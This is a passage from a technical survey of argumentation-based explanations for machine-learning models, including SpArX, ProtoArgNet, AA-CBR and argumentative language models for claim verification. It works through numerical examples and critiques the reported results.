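Engineers who compress networks usually retrain them to recover lost accuracy. Ayoobi and colleagues don't retrain theirs, because the explanation is supposed to describe the original network.

A numerical example of the merge adds a second hidden neuron, h₂, to the bank's network. h₂ behaves much like h₁, and both feed into the output c, the prediction of repayment, which has a bias of −1.

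| | Weight for income | Weight for missed payments | Bias | Activation | Weight towards c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| h₂ | 2.4 | −1.2 | −1 | 0.550 | 0.5 |
| Merged neuron H | 2.2 | −1.1 | −1 | 0.525 | 2.0 |

In the original network, c receives 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.025. Adding the bias of −1 gives c log-odds of 0.025 and a strength of 0.506. In the merged network, c receives 2 × 0.525 = 1.05, and its strength is 0.512. SpArX has to sum the outgoing weights because H replaces two neurons. If it averaged them as well, c would receive only half the support and its strength would drop to 0.38.

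In general, the weight of the edge from a group C₁ to a group C₂ in the next layer is

w = (1/|C₂|) Σ W_ji, summed over every i in C₁ and every j in C₂,

where W_ji is the original weight from neuron i to neuron j. This is the value that minimizes the squared differences between the merged weight, divided by the number of senders, and the original weights. Ideally one would minimize the differences in activations instead, but Ayoobi and colleagues found no simple formula for that and call their choice a heuristic.

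Grouping by activation can remove opposing reasons from the graph. Suppose that, in the toy example, h₁ has a weight of 1.5 towards c and h₂ has a weight of −1.5. Their activations are still similar, so SpArX would merge them, and their outgoing weights would add up to 0. The strength of c would change only from about 0.25 to 0.27, but the graph would lose a support and an attack. That seems a considerable loss for an explanation made of reasons for and against.

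Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method with a network for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first and third of its four hidden neurons are active only for the input (0, 1), with activations of 1.7 and 1.8. The second and fourth are active only for (1, 0), with activations of 2.3 and 1.5. The neurons are 0.1 apart in the first pair and 0.8 apart in the second, while neurons from different pairs are more than 2 apart, so K-means groups them into these pairs. Merging each pair gives two arguments that both support the output. The second input supports the first argument and attacks the second, and the first input does the reverse. The graph thus shows how the network computes XOR, with one argument for each case in which only one input is 1.

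### Global and local explanations

The weights above give a global explanation, a single graph meant to hold for all inputs. A local explanation keeps the same groups of neurons but adjusts the edge weights to one input. SpArX generates random variations of that input and gives the closer ones more influence. It borrows this technique from LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. For each variation, SpArX calculates how much the original neurons in a group send to the next layer. The edge weight is that amount divided by the activation of the merged neuron, averaged over the variations.

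For the loan applicant, and using only the applicant's own data with no variations, h₁ and h₂ sent 1.025 to c, and H has an activation of 0.525. The local weight is 1.025/0.525 ≈ 1.95 instead of 2, and c gets back its original strength of 0.506. A different applicant would get a slightly different weight. (The published formula adds up the contributions of the variations without requiring their closeness weights to total 1. Without that requirement, even a neuron that SpArX had not merged with any other would get the wrong weight.)

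The choice between a global and a local graph affects which questions an explanation can answer. A bank that wants to audit its lending model needs the global graph. The local graph is better for an applicant who wants to understand one refusal, but its weights may not hold for a similar applicant.

Ayoobi and colleagues show both kinds for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and merged these into three. In the global graph, one merged neuron attacks the prediction of reoffending and two support it. Ten or more prior offences and a feature named "is_recid" attack the attacking neuron and support one of the supporting neurons, so they count towards reoffending in two ways. The other supporting neuron depends only on "is_violent_recid".

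Ayoobi and colleagues check these readings against the data. More than 99% of people with the first two features reoffended, and so did everyone with the third. They take this as confirmation of the readings, but percentages that high, and the names of the features, suggest that the dataset is recording the later offences themselves. If so, the network was predicting reoffending from inputs that already recorded it. An auditor could have discovered this from the graph, which is a better argument for using it than the one in the paper, though a list of feature importances would probably have raised the same suspicion.

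### Compressing layer by layer

In a network with several hidden layers, errors from merging can build up. The merged neuron H sent 1.05 to the next layer instead of the 1.025 that the original neurons sent, so the neurons in that layer start from slightly wrong values. Merging those neurons adds another error, and the layer after that receives both. SpArX still chooses its groups in every layer from the original network's activations, even though the compressed network has different activations in the later layers.

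Kim and Lee's method, iterative layer-by-layer compression (ILLC), groups and merges the neurons of the first hidden layer exactly as SpArX does. It then runs the data through the compressed layer, uses the resulting values to calculate the second layer's activations, and groups the second layer's neurons based on those activations. It repeats this through the last hidden layer. Neurons that behave alike in the original network but differently in the compressed one should therefore end up in separate groups.

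Kim and Lee's algorithm changes only which neurons are merged, which may be why most of the improvements in their tests are modest. It still averages the incoming weights and sums the outgoing ones. They describe it as compensating for the error of one layer in the next, but it never adjusts a weight to cancel an error that has already occurred. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, they also found that the error rose sharply at two points. They connect these jumps with dead neurons, ReLU neurons whose output is stuck at or near 0.

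### Choosing what to show

SpArX and ILLC start from the complete network and reduce it. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) instead selects only the parts that a reader might want to see. Its method produces a graph for one prediction at a time, in three steps.

The first step is to choose the nodes, which can be single neurons or groups of them. They come from the input, one or more hidden layers, and the output. The chosen layers need not be adjacent. One node can influence another if the network contains a path between them.

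The second step is to measure each influence and label it as an attack or a support. The simplest measure is the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. A positive product means support and a negative one means attack, which avoids the problem of negative strengths. The labels can therefore differ between inputs.

The third step is to choose how much of the graph to show and in what form. A reader might get an interactive diagram, or a conversation in which the system gives the strongest reason for the prediction and then the strongest reason against it.

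Albini and colleagues built three versions. The first explains a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network reads up to 150 words of an article. Its 20 filters, neurons that scan the text for short patterns, pass their results to the output. This version calculates the influences with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output's value backwards through the network and gives each neuron a share according to its contribution. A filter with a positive share supports the predicted topic, and one with a negative share attacks it. The same technique then divides each filter's share among the words in the article. For one article that the network classified as business news, the graph had 73 arguments, but Albini and colleagues display only the three strongest supporters and attackers.

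These strengths are the shares themselves, not values that a scoring rule computes from base scores. Albini and colleagues chose the technique partly because each argument's strength then equals the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. A reader can therefore work out the new total after removing an argument, but the network might not produce that total without the corresponding filter.

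The second version explains VGG16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Its nodes are the pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer, and the winning class. Since a pixel can affect many filters, and each pairing counts as a separate argument, one picture produced a graph with 1,472,224 arguments. The display shows eight filters. This version has no attacks, so the graph contains only reasons for the classification. Albini and colleagues left attacks out because they thought they had no natural role in this task and wanted to keep things simple.

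The third version, for a small network trained on COMPAS, adds a relation called critical support. One neuron critically supports another if the second would switch off without it. The test is to subtract the first neuron's contribution from the second neuron's activation and see whether anything is left. This test is unreliable because the hidden neurons use a hyperbolic tangent followed by ReLU. If a neuron's inputs total 2, its activation is only about 0.96, so an input that contributes 1 counts as critical even though the neuron would still be active with the remaining 1.

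### ProtoArgNet: an image classifier with an argument layer

All these methods explain networks trained without argumentation in mind. In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) instead design the classifier to be easier to translate into an argument graph. Like other prototype-based models, it classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, or prototypes, such as the beak of one species of bird.

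ResNet-50, a standard image network, first turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region. The model then compares every cell with 1,024 prototypes. It keeps only the best match for each prototype, and if several prototypes match the same cell, it keeps only the strongest. At most 49 prototypes therefore remain active, each with a known position.

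The next layers work like a feed-forward network, except that each "neuron" is a small map of the image instead of a single number. The main experiments use one hidden layer of 400 maps. The output is one map per class, called the super-prototype, in which some regions count for the class and others against it. The sum of the map's values is the class's score. To explain a decision, Ayoobi and colleagues merge similar hidden maps with the SpArX method and translate the result into a QBAF.

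They demonstrate this with a photograph of a Baird's sparrow whose tail they had coloured black. The prototypes for the beak, eye, neck and wing support hidden maps that in turn support the classification "Baird's sparrow", while the prototype for the tail supports a hidden map that attacks this classification. The model still classifies the bird correctly, and the explanation shows that the tail counted against that result.

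Ayoobi and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with that of eight other prototype models on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | ProtoArgNet | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| Cars | Car models | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Brain Tumor MRI | Three tumour types or no tumour | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| SHAPES | Positions of triangles and circles | 99.8% | 50.6% |

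The model has a large lead on SHAPES, a dataset that Ayoobi and colleagues adapted to demonstrate what their model adds. An image belongs to the positive class if a triangle and a circle are at opposite ends of the same row. The other models detect which shapes occur but not where, so they can do no better than chance. On the real photographs, the lead is between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary ResNet-50 without prototypes, so it doesn't show whether, and by how much, the more readable design lowers accuracy.

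Merging cut the number of hidden maps by 94%, to 24, but accuracy on the bird data fell only from 85.4% to 85.1%.

ProtoArgNet falls between an intrinsic and a post-hoc explanation. The prototypes and their positions determine the decision, and before any merging the graph describes the network's last layers exactly. But the graph covers only the layers after ResNet-50. Whether a patch of feathers "looks like" a prototype depends on numbers that ResNet-50 produces, and the graph contains no arguments about those numbers.

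### The content of a hidden argument

The merged neuron H supports the prediction of repayment with a weight of 2. That relation makes it an argument in the formal sense, as Ayoobi and colleagues note in *ProtoArgNet*. This is enough for calculation, but H can't yet be given as a reason. An applicant who doesn't know what H represents can't dispute it the way they could dispute "you have missed payments in the past". Albini and colleagues admit that the filters in their graphs are "basically 'black-boxes'" to users.

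SpArX describes a hidden argument by the set of inputs that affect it most. It draws them as a word cloud, with supporters in green, attackers in red, and larger type for larger weights. H would appear as a large green "income" and a smaller red "missed payments". This works tolerably well for a single hidden layer. But an argument in the second layer is described by a set of these sets, and one in the third by a set of sets of sets. By the fifth layer, the description is probably too deeply nested for anyone to work through.

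Albini and colleagues use examples instead. For each filter in the news classifier, they make a word cloud of the phrases from the training texts that activate it most. For VGG16, they generate an artificial image that activates the filter as strongly as possible. One filter behind the prediction "electric guitar" seemed to respond to the strings. For the COMPAS network, they suggest pie charts of the inputs.

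ProtoArgNet comes closest to giving its arguments content from the start. After training, it replaces every prototype with the most similar patch from a training image, so each input to the argument layer has a picture, though some of these pictures show patches of background that mean nothing to people. The hidden maps have no pictures, so a reader has to interpret them through the prototypes that support them. *Argumentative Interpretable Image Classification* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2024) describes an earlier version of the model that handled its hidden neurons, called meta-arguments, in much the same way.

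These methods show the evidence that a hidden argument responds to, but the reader has to supply the claim. H could mean "the applicant can afford the repayments" or "the applicant resembles earlier customers who repaid". Both fit the word cloud, but they have different implications for an applicant with a low income and a large inheritance. Such a claim is only worth printing on the graph if it predicts how the neuron behaves in new cases.

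Albini and colleagues ran an experiment close to such a test. They showed people a filter's word cloud and four phrases, one of which activated the filter strongly, and asked which phrase fitted. People chose correctly 65.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The clouds therefore convey something real about the filters, but they are not good labels, because they misled people about a third of the time. Ayoobi and colleagues left studies of how people understand SpArX's clouds to future work.

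### How large the networks are

| Method | Largest network | Part that the graph covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpArX | 5 hidden layers of 500 neurons | All layers, after merging |
| ILLC | 20 hidden layers of 500 neurons | All layers, after merging |
| Deep Argumentative Explanations | VGG16 | Pixels, one layer of 512 filters, and one output |
| ProtoArgNet | ResNet-50 with 1,024 prototypes | Only the layers after the prototypes |

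These sizes make the methods look somewhat better than they are. SpArX's largest network predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Removing 80% of its hidden neurons still leaves 500 merged ones and about 46,000 edges. Ayoobi and colleagues measure the mental effort of reading a graph by multiplying the numbers of merged neurons in its hidden layers, which here gives ten billion. The graph they interpret in words had three merged neurons, and even there they hid the weaker edges to make the drawing legible. ILLC's 20-layer network classified tumours from 30 measurements, with data on 569 cases, a task that a far smaller network could do.

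None of these papers applies its method to a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Kim and Lee say they have yet to handle skip connections, which carry values past a layer, or normalization layers, which rescale values. Transformers contain both. They also have attention layers, which recalculate how much one word affects another for each text, so there is no fixed weight between two words whose sign would show whether the edge is an attack or a support. The approach of Albini and colleagues might work here, because it needs only a measure of influence for one input at a time. Someone would still have to choose a handful of components from a model with billions of weights and find out what each of them means.

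## Extracting arguments from other kinds of model

Someone has to work out what a hidden neuron stands for before it can be used as an argument. Many other models consist of parts that people can already understand, such as the variables in a probabilistic model, the conditions in a decision tree, the director of a film or the record of a past applicant. It is less obvious when one of these parts attacks or supports another, and the test for this differs between kinds of model.

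### Bayesian classifiers

A Bayesian classifier works out the most probable answer from a table of conditional probabilities. Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020), in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, turn its variables into arguments. They draw an edge from variable x to variable y if the classifier uses x to infer y. To label the edge, they change x to each of its other possible values, keep the other inputs fixed, and recalculate the probability of the classifier's original answer for y. x supports y if every change lowers that probability, and attacks y if every change raises it.

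Their running example chains two small classifiers. One predicts rain from air pressure and temperature. The other predicts whether somebody will play outside, using the rain prediction, the wind and the temperature. The rain classifier has these probabilities:

| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Low pressure | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| High pressure | 0.25 | 0.98 |
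| Low temperature | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Medium temperature | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| High temperature | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On a day with low pressure and medium temperature, the product for rain is 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.1256 and the product for no rain is 0.33 × 0.02 × 0.49 ≈ 0.0032. The probability of rain is therefore 0.1256/(0.1256 + 0.0032) ≈ 0.975. With high pressure it would be 0.21, so low pressure supports the prediction of rain. Because high pressure would also change the prediction to no rain, low pressure is a "critical influence" in a separate, counterfactual version of the graph.

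Changing the temperature from medium to high would raise the probability of rain to 0.9995, but changing it to low would leave it at 0.975. A value counts as an attack only if every swap would raise the probability, so medium temperature gets no edge. Rago and colleagues therefore offer a looser rule, which compares the current probability with the average over the other values, weighted by how common they are. That average is about 0.987, which is higher than the current 0.975, so medium temperature now attacks the prediction.

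The predicted rain in turn supports the prediction that the person won't play outside, while the low wind attacks that prediction. The graph shows that low pressure matters to the second prediction because it indicates rain.

The temperature's label also depends on the comparison. The two rules compare a medium temperature with other temperatures, but it could instead be compared with not knowing the temperature. In log-odds, the prior contributes 0.71, low pressure adds 3.62 and medium temperature subtracts 0.67. The total of 3.66 again gives a probability of 0.975. This is exactly the logistic rule with a base score of 0.67, and under this comparison medium temperature is clearly an attack. Rago and colleagues leave such edge weights to future work.

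The sums are this simple only because the classifier treats pressure and temperature as independent given whether it rains. In a general Bayesian network, evidence can affect the answer through several overlapping paths. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that extracts approximately independent arguments from such a network and scores them. The scores only approximate the final odds, and networks of more than 100 variables would need a more efficient implementation.

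The strict and loose rules trade coverage against reliability. On a German credit dataset, the strict rule labels only about 52% of the influences. The loose rule labels all of them, but in 18.5% of the influences tested, changing a "supporter" could make the prediction more probable or changing an "attacker" could make it less so. LIME and SHAP had the same problem in 20.8% and 19.8% of influences, respectively. Rago and colleagues report that their loose rule does significantly better than both on every single-label dataset, though on their parole data LIME's rate was slightly lower, at 13.2% against 13.3% for the loose rule. Their method has a clearer advantage in computation. For a medical network of 20 variables, the strict rule needs fewer than 60 predictions per explanation, while LIME uses 5,000 by default.

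### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree is a set of rules, exactly one of which applies to any given input. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, create one argument for every class, one for every rule, and one for every range of values that the forest distinguishes. These arguments have the following edges:

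- Ranges of the same feature attack each other, because a patient can't be both under and over 35.
- A range attacks every rule whose conditions it contradicts.
- A rule supports the class it votes for and attacks all the other classes.

One example is a forest of two trees that diagnoses patients from their age and three symptoms. The first tree gives a positive diagnosis if symptom A is present, or if A is absent and B is present, and a negative one otherwise. For a 25-year-old with A and B, the argument "A is present" defeats the two rules that require A to be absent. The remaining rule supports a positive diagnosis, as does the surviving rule in the second tree. If the patient lacks B, the second tree votes negative. The positive class then has one supporter and one attacker, so it stays undecided, as does the forest.

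Potyka and colleagues give a proof that the graph matches the forest on every input that doesn't produce a tie. The proof works for two classes but has a gap for three or more. The graph accepts a class only if its supporters outnumber its attackers, so the class needs more than half of the votes. The forest, as they define it, returns the class with the most votes. If seven trees split their votes three, two and two, the forest returns the class with three votes, but in the graph that class has four attackers and isn't accepted. The gap doesn't affect their experiments, which count the forest's own votes.

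The graph's main use is to find reasons that hold for the whole forest rather than for one patient. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for a class if every input with those values gets that class (ties aside). It is a necessary reason if no input gets the class without them. In the example, having symptom B and being 35 or younger is sufficient for a positive diagnosis, and the absence of A is necessary for a negative one.

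Exact answers take a lot of computation. Even for trees with yes-or-no features and at most four rules each, deciding whether any input produces a tie is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every forest. Potyka and colleagues therefore estimate the answers with a program that draws random inputs, runs the forest on them, discards ties, and counts how often a candidate reason and a class occur together. A reason counts as almost sufficient if at least 90% of the inputs with that reason get the class, provided the reason also makes the class at least 10% more likely than before. Drawing 10,000 inputs took about 50 seconds on a laptop.

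In a forest trained to recognize poisonous mushrooms, a foul odour was sufficient in 99% of the samples. This figure helps explain the forest, but it describes artificial samples rather than real mushrooms. The program gives every combination of feature values the same chance, so about half of the samples had a foul odour and only 1,380 of the 10,000 came out as edible.

Numerical features cause a different problem, because the forest's thresholds can cut them into very thin slices. One almost sufficient reason for diabetes was a family history score between 1.180 and 1.181, based on 44 samples. A range this narrow is not a believable reason for a diagnosis, and with so many slices to test, some will pass the 90% mark by chance.

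### Recommender systems

In a recommender system, the natural arguments are the items and their aspects, such as a film's director or genre. Čyras and colleagues describe a system by Rago, Cocarascu and Toni (2018) that predicts ratings partly from similar users' ratings and partly by passing ratings along the connections between items and aspects. Connections in the graph are labelled according to their effect on the predicted rating.

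In a simplified version with invented numbers, ratings run from −1 to 1, and a film's predicted rating is the average of the ratings for its aspects. A user's past ratings imply 0.7 for the director and −0.4 for the genre. The lead actor gets 0 because the user has no opinion of them. The film's predicted rating is then 0.1, with the director as a supporter and the genre as an attacker.

The actor, with a rating of 0, is neither an attack nor a support, but still moves the film's rating towards 0, because the average would be 0.15 without the actor. The 2018 system has a third relation, neutralising, for aspects like this. A successor from 2020 uses only attacks and supports.

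Mildly positive aspects are harder to label. Suppose the film also has a composer with a rating of 0.05, which lowers the average from 0.1 to 0.0875. The composer is a supporter if the label is based on the user's taste, but an attacker if it is based on the change in the average. A user who reads "not recommended because of the composer" would reasonably object that they like the composer.

Both systems' graphs only approximate the calculation behind the ratings. The systems also need data about aspects, which not every shop or streaming service has. Another system from 2019 extracts arguments from the text of film reviews and uses the resulting graph to calculate each film's score, so its explanations are intrinsic.

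### Past cases as arguments

Case-based reasoning decides a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. In AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, which Čyras, Satoh and Toni introduced in 2016, the precedents are the arguments and Dung's grounded extension gives the decision. Suppose a bank approves any applicant about whom it knows nothing, and has three precedents:

| Precedent | Facts | Decision |
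|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Refused |
| 2 | Missed payments, bank error | Approved |
| 3 | Low income | Refused |

The default decision, approval, is also an argument, but it has no facts. A precedent attacks another argument if their decisions differ and the precedent has all of that argument's facts and at least one more. If several precedents with the same decision could attack an argument, and each includes all the facts of the one before it, only the one with the fewest facts attacks. Here precedents 1 and 3 attack the default, and precedent 2 attacks precedent 1.

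A new applicant's record shows missed payments, a bank error and a long employment history. The new case attacks every precedent that has a fact the applicant lacks, which removes precedent 3. Nothing attacks precedent 2, which defeats precedent 1. Both attackers of the default are now defeated, so the default is in the grounded extension and the bank approves the loan. The bank would have refused the loan if the default were not in the grounded extension.

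Precedent 2 plays the same role here as argument b in the loan graph, except that the graph now determines the decision. The long employment history has no effect because no precedent mentions it. AA-CBR relies only on the precedents and has no built-in rule that a steady job favours the applicant.

The method can therefore make mistakes that a loan officer would not. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, discuss contradictory precedents. If the bank has only two precedents, both for applicants with missed payments, and one was refused and the other approved, the precedents attack each other and neither is accepted. The default isn't accepted either, so the bank refuses the next applicant with missed payments even though no accepted precedent supports the refusal.

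They also prove that a new precedent can change later decisions even if it was decided exactly as the system predicted. The three precedents above show how, once the bank adds a fourth in which it approved someone with a low income and a guarantor:

1. An applicant has missed payments, a bank error and a low income, but no guarantor. The bank refuses, because nothing answers the low income.
2. The next applicant has the same three facts and a guarantor. The bank should approve, since precedent 2 answers the missed payments and precedent 4 answers the low income.
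3. But if the bank has recorded the first refusal as precedent 5, that precedent attacks precedent 2. The missed payments count again, and the bank refuses the second applicant.

The first applicant was refused because of income, but precedent 5 now works as an exception to the bank-error rule. Paulino-Passos and Toni define a variant that avoids this by using only "surprising" and "sufficient" precedents. It would exclude precedent 5, because the system had already predicted that outcome. The variant can also handle contradictory precedents.

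Newer versions try to loosen the method's requirements. The original AA-CBR needs yes-or-no facts, two possible decisions and a way to tell which precedents are relevant. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes its facts from the splits of a decision tree, so it can handle numbers such as age. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) applies the method to images using slot attention, which separates a picture into objects. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) lets precedents with the same decision support each other, replaces the grounded extension with a scoring rule, and allows more than two decisions. However, its definition puts edges between every pair of precedents. A thousand precedents would give about a million edges, many perhaps with negligible weight, and the short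 chain of precedents that made the loan decision easy to follow would be hard to find.

Real precedents are also usually written in prose. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, assign a language model to each precedent. Each model reads its precedent, judges whether the new applicant's facts cover it and, if so, lists which of the applicant's facts occur in it. A program then builds the AA-CBR graph from the answers. They tested this method on synthetic credit card applications with ten possible facts, and compared it with putting all the precedents in one prompt. The scores below are for GPT-4o and show how often each method reached the same decision as exact AA-CBR, first with refusal as the default and then with approval.

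| Facts in the new case | Chance that a precedent is relevant | Argument graph | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.60 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.62 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.80 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of facts grows. I think the second column offers a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. When the new case has all ten facts, every precedent is relevant, so the model can't wrongly include an irrelevant one. With six facts, hardly any precedent is relevant, but the model tends to classify too many as relevant, and the graph does worse than a coin toss. The argumentation is exact, so the errors come from reading the precedents. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may read them better.

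### Black boxes and conflicting samples

These methods require looking inside the model or building it from precedents. Somebody outside the bank may have only a sample of applicants and the model's decisions on them. They can still look for sufficient reasons, but a reason that holds in the sample may not hold for other applicants.

Suppose the sample contains two applicants. The model approved one with a steady income and a clean record, and refused one with an irregular income and missed payments. "A steady income is enough for approval" fits the sample, and so does "missed payments are enough for refusal". But both reasons apply to a third applicant with a steady income and missed payments. The model can't both approve and refuse this applicant, so at least one of the reasons is wrong.

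Leila Amgoud and co-authors proposed in 2023 to resolve such conflicts by argumentation. In the example, each reason is an argument and the two attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. The two applicants can then get only longer explanations, such as "a steady income together with a clean record", which repeats everything known about the applicant. A preferred extension keeps one of the short reasons, but the sample gives no basis for choosing between them.

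Argumentation can make the explanations consistent with each other without making them true. If the bank lets outsiders query its model, one more query about the third applicant would be more informative than any choice of extension. Querying the model about every possible applicant is impractical, however, since 20 yes-or-no features already allow more than a million different applicants.

### Templates

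The simplest way to produce arguments is to fill in a template, which might read "The model predicts … because …, although …; if … had been different, it would have predicted …". A feature importance method such as LIME or SHAP fills the first part, with features that support the prediction after "because" and features that count against it after "although". A counterfactual, a small change to the input that reverses the prediction, fills the rest. For the rainy day, the result could be "The model predicts rain because the pressure is low, although the temperature is medium; if the pressure had been high, it would have predicted no rain."

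This template produces sentences that read like arguments, and it needs no new theory. Rago and colleagues treat LIME and SHAP in essentially this way when they turn the signs of the importances into attacks and supports. But each sentence is no more reliable than the importances it is built from, and it makes an unreliable one sound like a considered reason. In their example, LIME gives the wind a negative contribution to the prediction of rain. The template would print "although the wind is low", even though the rain classifier has no input for wind. In the medical network, SHAP counted a patient's age in favour of a diagnosis that became more probable when Rago and colleagues changed the age.

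A template filled from LIME or SHAP also can't show that the bank error matters only because of the missed payments, since their lists connect each feature only to the output.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other data | What the graph reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifiers | Structure and probabilities | None | The direction of each influence |
| Random forests | All the rules in all the trees | None | Every untied decision, if there are two classes |
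| Recommender systems | How predicted ratings are calculated | Ratings and item aspects | The calculation, approximately |
| AA-CBR | None, since it is the model | Past cases with decisions | Its own decisions |
| Reasons from a sample | Outputs only | A sample of inputs | The sampled decisions |
| Templates | Depends on the method that fills them | Feature importances or counterfactuals | Whatever that method gets right |

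The bank can use any of these methods on a suitable model, but a regulator with query access is limited to the last three. AA-CBR is more useful to the regulator than the table suggests, because the regulator can use chosen inputs as the "past cases" and the bank model's outputs as the "decisions". The precedents then become a post-hoc explanation of that model. The regulator would get a graph with edges between reasons, such as the one from the bank error to the missed payments, without access to the model's internals. But this graph would be a second model trained to imitate the first, and an edge in it would show only that the sampled outputs fit that pattern.

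## Language models that write arguments for and against a claim

The regulator's graph needs past cases described by facts such as missed payments or a guarantor. Someone checking a historical or medical claim usually has no such list of facts. But a language model can write reasons for and against the claim in ordinary sentences, which people can read directly, unlike the hidden neurons of a classifier.

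*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs. The paper compares ArgLLMs with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer may not follow from the written steps. In an ArgLLM, the model supplies only the arguments and base scores, and a scoring rule computes the answer from them. The answer therefore follows from the arguments, though they may not be the model's own reasons.

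### From a claim to a verdict

One of the paper's examples is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", which Freedman and colleagues gave to Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may reply "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument. Mixtral's supporting argument begins "Kepler's works were once controversial", and its attacking argument begins "Without access to precise historical records".
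2. A second prompt casts the model as an analyst, who gives a percentage for how compelling each argument is. The percentage should reflect both the argument's accuracy and its bearing on the claim. The supporter received 0.85 and the attacker 0.70.
3. The claim needs a base score of its own. This is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's direct estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.
4. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, which was 0.75.
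5. A strength above 0.5 gives the verdict "true", and anything else gives "false".

The supporter leads by 0.15, so DF-QuAD turns a base score τ into τ + (1 − τ) × 0.15, which equals 0.75 when τ is about 0.71. The arguments therefore raised the claim's score only from about 0.71 to 0.75, and the verdict would have been "true" without them. The attacker would have needed a lead of about 0.29 to reverse the verdict. Yet Mixtral called the same claim false both when asked directly and with chain-of-thought prompting.

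The attacking argument opens with a lack of precise records. That is a reason to withhold judgement, not to think that Spain never banned Kepler's works, but the argument still received a score of 0.70.

The example has a depth of 1, so both arguments bear directly on the claim. At depth 2, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim. DF-QuAD then starts from the outermost four. Suppose an objection to the argument about missing records had a base score of 0.8, and a reason supporting that argument had only 0.3. The argument's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and the claim's score would rise to about 0.85 if the claim's supporter kept the same score.

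Users can dispute an argument or its base score, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive system for such reasoning.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues rewrote three sets of questions and answers as claims, and tested 500 claims from each, half of them true. The claims in TruthfulClaim cover common misconceptions, those in StrategyClaim require a strategy for combining facts, and those in MedClaim come from medical board examinations and include background information. The researchers used seven language models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini.

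The following accuracies are means over the seven models, calculated from the published results. For "estimated confidence", the model gives a percentage for the claim, and anything over 50% counts as "true".

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Estimated confidence | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
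| ArgLLM, neutral claim score, depth 1 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim score, depth 2 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim score, depth 1 | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim score, depth 2 | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. Mean accuracies support this on the first two datasets, but on MedClaim the ArgLLMs score about four points lower. Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the depth-1 version with an estimated claim score beat chain-of-thought four times, tied once and lost 16 times. Most of the losses were small, and with 500 claims a single accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four points. The largest win was on TruthfulClaim, where Mixtral scored 81%, against 76% with chain-of-thought.

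The estimated-confidence row helps isolate what the arguments contribute, because an ArgLLM can take that same estimate as the claim's base score and then adjust it using the arguments. At depth 1, the adjustment raised mean accuracy by about one point on TruthfulClaim and by less on StrategyClaim, and lowered it by one point on MedClaim. When the claim started from a neutral score, so that only the arguments determined its final score, accuracy was three to six points lower than with the estimate alone. The arguments hardly improved the verdicts, though they may still be useful as an explanation.

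A second layer of arguments, which should help expose bad ones in the first, raised mean accuracy by one to two points when the claim score was neutral. But it slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets when the claim score was estimated, despite requiring more than twice as many model calls.

In a pilot with Mistral and Mixtral, the wording of the prompts affected accuracy more than the arguments did. Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and scoring arguments, and mean accuracy with an estimated claim score ranged from 59.1% to 67.5%. For any given scoring prompt, adding the arguments changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 percentage points compared with using the claim's estimated score alone. For the main experiments, they used the combination that performed best in the pilot.

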